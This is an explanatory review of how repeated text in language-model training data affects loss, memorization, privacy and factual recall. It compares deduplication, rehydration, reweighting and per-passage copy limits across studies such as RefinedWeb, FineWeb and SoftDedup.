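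Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size, using a standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter. Hernandez and colleagues had given every model the same number of tokens, which was far too many for a small model and too few for a large one. The new study again took 10 percent of the tokens from a repeated pool and found the worst results at intermediate repeat counts.

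| Model size | Most damaging number of repeats | Size of the repeated pool | Share of compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million parameters | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

The last column means that the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on two thirds of the computation. Across the runs, the peak loss was only 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repeats. But loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in computation. The team estimated the relation between loss and computation from just six models, so the overall pattern is more certain than the exact percentages.

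A rough calculation casts doubt on the idea that the damage comes from using up the model's capacity. At a loss of about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token, the most harmful pool for the largest model contains about 19 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, that model could store about 18 times as much.

Chudnovsky and colleagues offer a statistical explanation, based on a linear regression that includes only some of the variables that affect an outcome. In any sample, the included variables correlate by chance with the unobserved ones. Adding independent examples tends to average these coincidences out, but copies of one example all repeat the same coincidence, and the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern. In simulations, the error on new data again peaked at an intermediate number of copies, so the effect isn't limited to language models.

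### Why four epochs do little harm

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole corpus instead of a small part of it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. From about 400 training runs, the team derived a formula for how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth:

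$$D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs of the same text are worth about 93 percent as much as an equal amount of fresh text, and 16 epochs about 66 percent. Any number of epochs is worth at most about 16 times the unique text.

The formula assumes that extra epochs eventually stop helping but never do harm. In some runs, however, such as one with 44 epochs, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula underestimates the final loss of these models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the predicted loss to account for harmful repetition.

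These results are compatible because they cover different combinations of repeat count and pool size.

| Repeated text | Times seen | Model size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole corpus of 44 billion tokens | 4 | 8.7 billion parameters | Loss 0.5% higher |
| 100 million tokens, making up 10% of training | 100 | 800 million | Equivalent to less than half the parameters |
| 4.5 million tokens, making up 10% of training | 155 | 344 million | A third of the compute |

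After four passes over a corpus far too large to memorize, a model is unlikely to have memorized any one page, so training mostly continues to teach it general patterns. A hundred passes over a small pool are enough for the model to memorize it, and the pool still makes up a large enough share of training to distort the rest of what the model learns.

It is less clear how many repeats are safe for large models, because the most damaging number of repeats falls as models grow. Chudnovsky and colleagues' fitted line puts that number at about 66 for a model with 800 million parameters, fairly close to the 100 found in 2022. For 8 billion parameters, the line gives about seven, which is also the most times that Olmo 3's developers repeated their best pages. But a model that size is 23 times larger than any in the study, and the team warns that the line must eventually stop holding because it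 predicts fewer than one repeat for very large models. Muennighoff and colleagues' model of about the same size performed well after four passes over all its training text. None of the three studies shows how seven passes over a tenth of the training text would affect a model of this size.

A model can copy repeated text even when the repetition does little harm to its general ability. The 61-word wedding passage that appears 61,036 times in C4 is an extreme case of a tiny pool of text repeated very often. Its copies make up too little of the corpus to do much harm to general ability, but a model is very likely to memorize the passage. A developer who looks only at benchmark scores might therefore see little reason to remove the text that models reproduce most readily.

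### Strict removal in RefinedWeb

RefinedWeb's developers removed near-duplicate documents and then exact repeats of more than 50 tokens. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, filtering for quality raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 52.7 to 54.3 percent, and deduplication raised it to 56.2. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores at the same three stages were 57.4, 58.2 and 59.8 percent. The team also applied its deduplication, without the quality filters, to four existing corpora.

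| Corpus | Text removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR-22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |

Every score rose, and the corpus with the most duplication gained the most. The gains for C4 and OSCAR-21.09 are small enough to be noise. The results are good evidence for removing copies from a crawl that nobody has deduplicated, but weak evidence for removing more from a corpus that is already fairly clean.

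RefinedWeb's deduplication also left more copies than its strict settings suggest. The full crawl was too large to process at once, so the team split it into 100 parts and deduplicated each separately. Two copies on different sites had only about a 1 percent chance of landing in the same part. If C copies of a page fall at random into N parts and the program keeps one per part, the expected number of survivors is

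$$N\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{C}\right]$$

For repeated passages, the program deletes every copy that has a match in the same part. Wang and colleagues show that the expected number of survivors is then

$$g_N(C)=C\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 100 parts, the two formulas give these numbers:

| Copies in the crawl | Whole pages left | Repeated passages left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
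| 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 |

The team also kept a list of web addresses and dropped any page whose address had already appeared in an earlier part. So ten crawls of one address would leave about one copy, but if Ana's biography were on ten different sites, nine or ten copies would probably survive. RefinedWeb in effect removed the largest clusters and left most small ones alone. Even so, Nasr and colleagues found little copied text in the output of a Falcon model trained largely on this corpus, as we would expect if heavy repetition causes most copying.

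### When copies are a sign of quality

*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web produced models that scored little better than models trained without deduplication, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb. FineWeb's developers had expected that removing more duplicates would produce better models, so they began by comparing documents across every snapshot, working back from the newest. This removed as much as 90 percent of the oldest snapshots. They trained the models on a sample of the 4 trillion tokens that remained.

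To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. It trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and another on 171 billion tokens from the removed text, which it had deduplicated separately. The second model did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

When the team instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them matched RefinedWeb's scores. The developers think that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 can be harmful.

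Suppose 1,000 useful pages stay online for years and each appears in 50 web snapshots, while 50,000 spam pages each appear in one. If the developer deduplicates each snapshot separately, useful pages make up half the corpus. Deduplicating across all the snapshots reduces their share to about 2 percent. Every useful page remains, but if a model is trained on a fixed number of tokens, most of them would now come from spam. In this case, the number of copies helps distinguish useful pages from spam, so a developer who removes copies needs another way to filter out the spam.

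The experiment is good evidence about the quality of the mixture, because the team trained two models on different samples of each version and averaged their scores. But it provides little evidence about the effects of repetition. The models trained on 350 billion tokens from a corpus of 20 trillion, so their training data would have included a page that appeared in all 96 snapshots only about 1.7 times on average. A developer who trains once on the entire corpus would show the model that page 96 times. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, even 64 exposures were enough for the largest model to recite many long excerpts. A policy can therefore look harmless in a short test and still cause a lot of copying in a full training run.

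Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SlimPajama-DC*, argue for removing duplicates across an entire collection, because deduplicating each source separately leaves overlap between sources such as web crawls, books and code. Their best model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 40.0 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for a model trained on the less deduplicated RedPajama corpus. However, the proportions of the sources also differed. The team's own models, all trained on text deduplicated across sources, ranged from 37.6 to 40.0 depending on the mixture, so the mixture could account for the whole gain.

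### Restoring copies after removing them

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all snapshots, then used the recorded size of each cluster to decide which documents to repeat, a step they call rehydration. Earlier, in 2024, Tang and colleagues had repeated the documents with the most copies most often, up to ten times for those with more than 1,000 duplicates. Penedo and colleagues found that such documents are generally of lower quality.

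They used their quality filters to set the weights instead. For each cluster size, they calculated the share of documents that the filters rejected. The size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, so each of its documents appears ten times. Sizes with above-average rejection rates got a weight of 1, and sizes in between got intermediate weights. If the filters reject 40 percent of all documents but only 20 percent at the best cluster size, a size with a 30 percent rejection rate gets a weight of about 5.5.

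In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of both the documents that had never had a duplicate and those that had very many. Most of the other languages the team checked showed the same pattern. Moderately repeated documents fared best, which fits the explanation for FineWeb's results. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores in the nine test languages, including some in which deduplication alone had made little difference.

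Restoring copies also restores the risk of memorization. Suppose clusters of ten have the lowest rejection rate. Rehydration would then bring back all ten copies of Ana's page, while each of Ben's pages, being its own cluster, would usually get a weight of 1. The corpus would again state each person's birthplace ten times, but only Ana's page would give the model ten chances to memorize its wording. A near-duplicate cluster can also contain pages with different facts, like the small-town articles in the earlier example, and repeating the one surviving page does not restore the facts from the others.

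### Reweighting text by how common it is

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing and instead train less often on common text. They first train a simple model that predicts each token from the previous three. A document's commonness, p, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. The developer sorts the documents by commonness into 20 groups and samples each group with a weight proportional to

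$$\left(\frac{1}{p_k}\right)^{T}$$

where p_k is the commonness level of group k and T controls how strongly the method penalizes common text. In the main experiment, the largest weight was ten times the smallest.

The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens to compare the original web text, the same text with near-duplicates removed, and a reweighted version of the original.

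| Test | Original | Near-duplicates removed | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tasks | 36.78 | 37.38 | 38.55 |
| TriviaQA | 15.89 | 17.71 | 16.39 |
| WebQuestions | 3.30 | 5.71 | 3.40 |
| Natural Questions | 4.13 | 4.60 | 5.37 |

Reweighting gave the best average, but removal did better on two of the three tests of factual recall, including TriviaQA. The team reports one score for each setting, and these small models answered few of the recall questions correctly, so the rankings could change with larger models.

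Commonness is also a loose measure of duplication. A page of ordinary phrases can score high without having any copies, and a much-copied page of unusual names and numbers can score low. Reweighting also let models trained on SlimPajama and RefinedWeb, which were already deduplicated, reach the same perplexity in 26 to 39 percent fewer steps. The benefit therefore probably comes partly from favouring less predictable text in general.

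A tenfold range of weights is too narrow to prevent memorization. If the developer trains a tenth as often on a passage with 61,036 copies, it still has the effect of about 6,100 copies. The method may also give more weight to an unusual private document that appears only once, since its names and details are hard to predict.

### Keeping some copies of a passage

Wang and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, sets a separate limit on the number of copies for each repeated passage. It splits documents at line breaks and sentence endings, then counts each passage across the whole corpus. Very frequent passages are mostly menus and notices, so the method cuts them hardest. It is also stricter with long passages than with short ones, because two writers are less likely to write the same long passage by chance.

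The limit builds on the formula for passages that survive deduplication in separate parts. Wang and colleagues noticed that splitting a corpus at random happens to preserve most rare repeats and remove most frequent ones, so they turned this accident into an explicit rule. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, the number to keep is

$$T(C,L)=\left\lceil 1+\big(g_N(C)-1\big)\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{L}{512}\right)\right\rceil$$

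where the outer brackets mean rounding up. N no longer refers to actual parts of the corpus and is simply set to 33.3. The rule gives these limits:

| Copies in the corpus | 100 characters long | 256 characters long | 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program may keep more copies than this, because it doesn't cut stretches shorter than 100 characters. It could keep seven of ten copies of a sentence that gives Ana's birthplace, but would keep only one copy of a long paragraph about her life. The rule allows several statements of a fact in short passages while limiting the long repeats that tests of verbatim memorization check for.

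The earlier section on factual recall gave the TriviaQA scores for most versions of Wang and colleagues' corpus. The table adds the average over all eight benchmarks and a version that limits repeated passages without first removing near-duplicate documents.

| Training text | Tokens left | Average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 | 78.75 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 | 77.92 |
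| Exact repeats also removed within each part | 937 billion | 52.79 | 78.06 |
| All but one copy of each passage also removed | 800 billion | 52.14 | 77.36 |
| Copies also limited by frequency and length | 905 billion | 52.90 | 78.89 |
| Copies limited, no documents removed | not reported | 52.92 | 78.06 |

Removing whole documents lowered the average slightly, whereas it had helped in RefinedWeb's tests. The starting corpora may explain the difference. RefinedWeb started with raw web pages. Wang and colleagues started with pages that a classifier had selected for educational value and that FineWeb's developers had already deduplicated within each snapshot. Most of the remaining copies were therefore probably decent pages from different snapshots, the kind FineWeb's developers had found harmful to remove.

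The new rule raised the average score by 0.8 points compared with keeping just one copy of each passage. It beat the older method of removing exact repeats within each part by only about 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores on individual tests varied much more. About half of the average's gain from 51.89 to 52.92 came from one set of school mathematics problems, while TriviaQA fell by 0.7 points.

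*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that three ways of removing repeated lines all did worse than deduplicating each snapshot separately. The methods kept one copy of each line, each longer line, or each run of three lines, and they removed 78 to 85 percent of the tokens. Removing lines can leave documents full of gaps, which Wang and colleagues tried to avoid by deleting only longer stretches.

### What recent developers do

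Recent open projects combine several of these policies. Olmo 3's developers removed copies and then repeated selected pages, as FineWeb2's did. The developers of GneissWeb, a 2026 corpus that Wang and colleagues describe, removed exact repeats within separate parts of the corpus, much as RefinedWeb's did.

Many developers therefore no longer aim for a corpus in which every text appears once. They remove accidental copies and then choose which texts to repeat. This gives them more control, but they usually choose texts for their quality or their effect on benchmarks, so they may still repeat a page that contains somebody's address.

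Muennighoff and colleagues tested deduplication on C4. They removed every sample that shared 100 characters with another, which cut the corpus from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, and trained on the rest for four epochs. The average score over 19 tasks did not improve, but they point out that deduplication may have benefits their benchmarks don't capture, such as less memorization.

The other corpus studies, which tested RefinedWeb, FineWeb, FineWeb2, *SoftDedup* and Wang and colleagues' method, also did not measure copied output, extraction of personal details or invented answers. They compared benchmark scores and, in one case, perplexity. FineWeb's developers protected privacy in another way, by replacing email addresses and public IP addresses in the released text. This works even for a page with only one copy, where deduplication can't help, but it leaves names, home addresses and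 medical details in place.

Developers could also replace extra copies with paraphrases. If a language model rewrote nine of Ana's ten pages, her case would resemble Ben's. The experiments described earlier suggest that this would reduce recitation and might improve recall. But it would also make it easier for someone who knows only her name to obtain her address. Any error in the rewriting would also add a false statement to the corpus. Wei and colleagues checked every paraphrase, but doing so for billions of pages would be expensive.

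The table compares the four policies. "Measured" means a controlled experiment tested the effect, even if only on a small scale or with planted text. "Inferred" means the entry follows from experiments on the number of copies or from how the method works. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't settle even the direction of the effect.

| Policy | Verbatim memorization | Privacy leakage | Recall of rare facts | Confabulation |
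|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict removal | **Measured.** Copied output fell about tenfold after one epoch. | **Measured.** Text with many copies leaks less. Text with one copy gains nothing. | **Inferred.** Facts on unique pages gain exposure. Facts found only in copies or templates lose it. | **Unknown.** |
| Capped copies | **Inferred.** Models rarely recite long prose after fewer than eight exposures. | **Inferred.** Even four copies can make a short biography easier to detect. | **Unknown.** TriviaQA scores rose, but its questions are mostly about better-known facts. | **Unknown.** |
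| Reweighting | **Inferred.** Common text has less effect, but the largest clusters still count thousands of times. | **Inferred.** Unusual private text may gain weight. | **Unknown.** Tests of recall disagree, and none isolates rare facts. | **Unknown.** Repeating selected examples reduced false statements in some small models. |
| Replacing copies with paraphrases | **Inferred.** A paraphrase adds much less than a copy to memorization of the original wording. | **Measured.** A large model still revealed most planted personal details. | **Measured.** For planted facts, the benefit over exact copies ranged from none to very large. | **Unknown.** |
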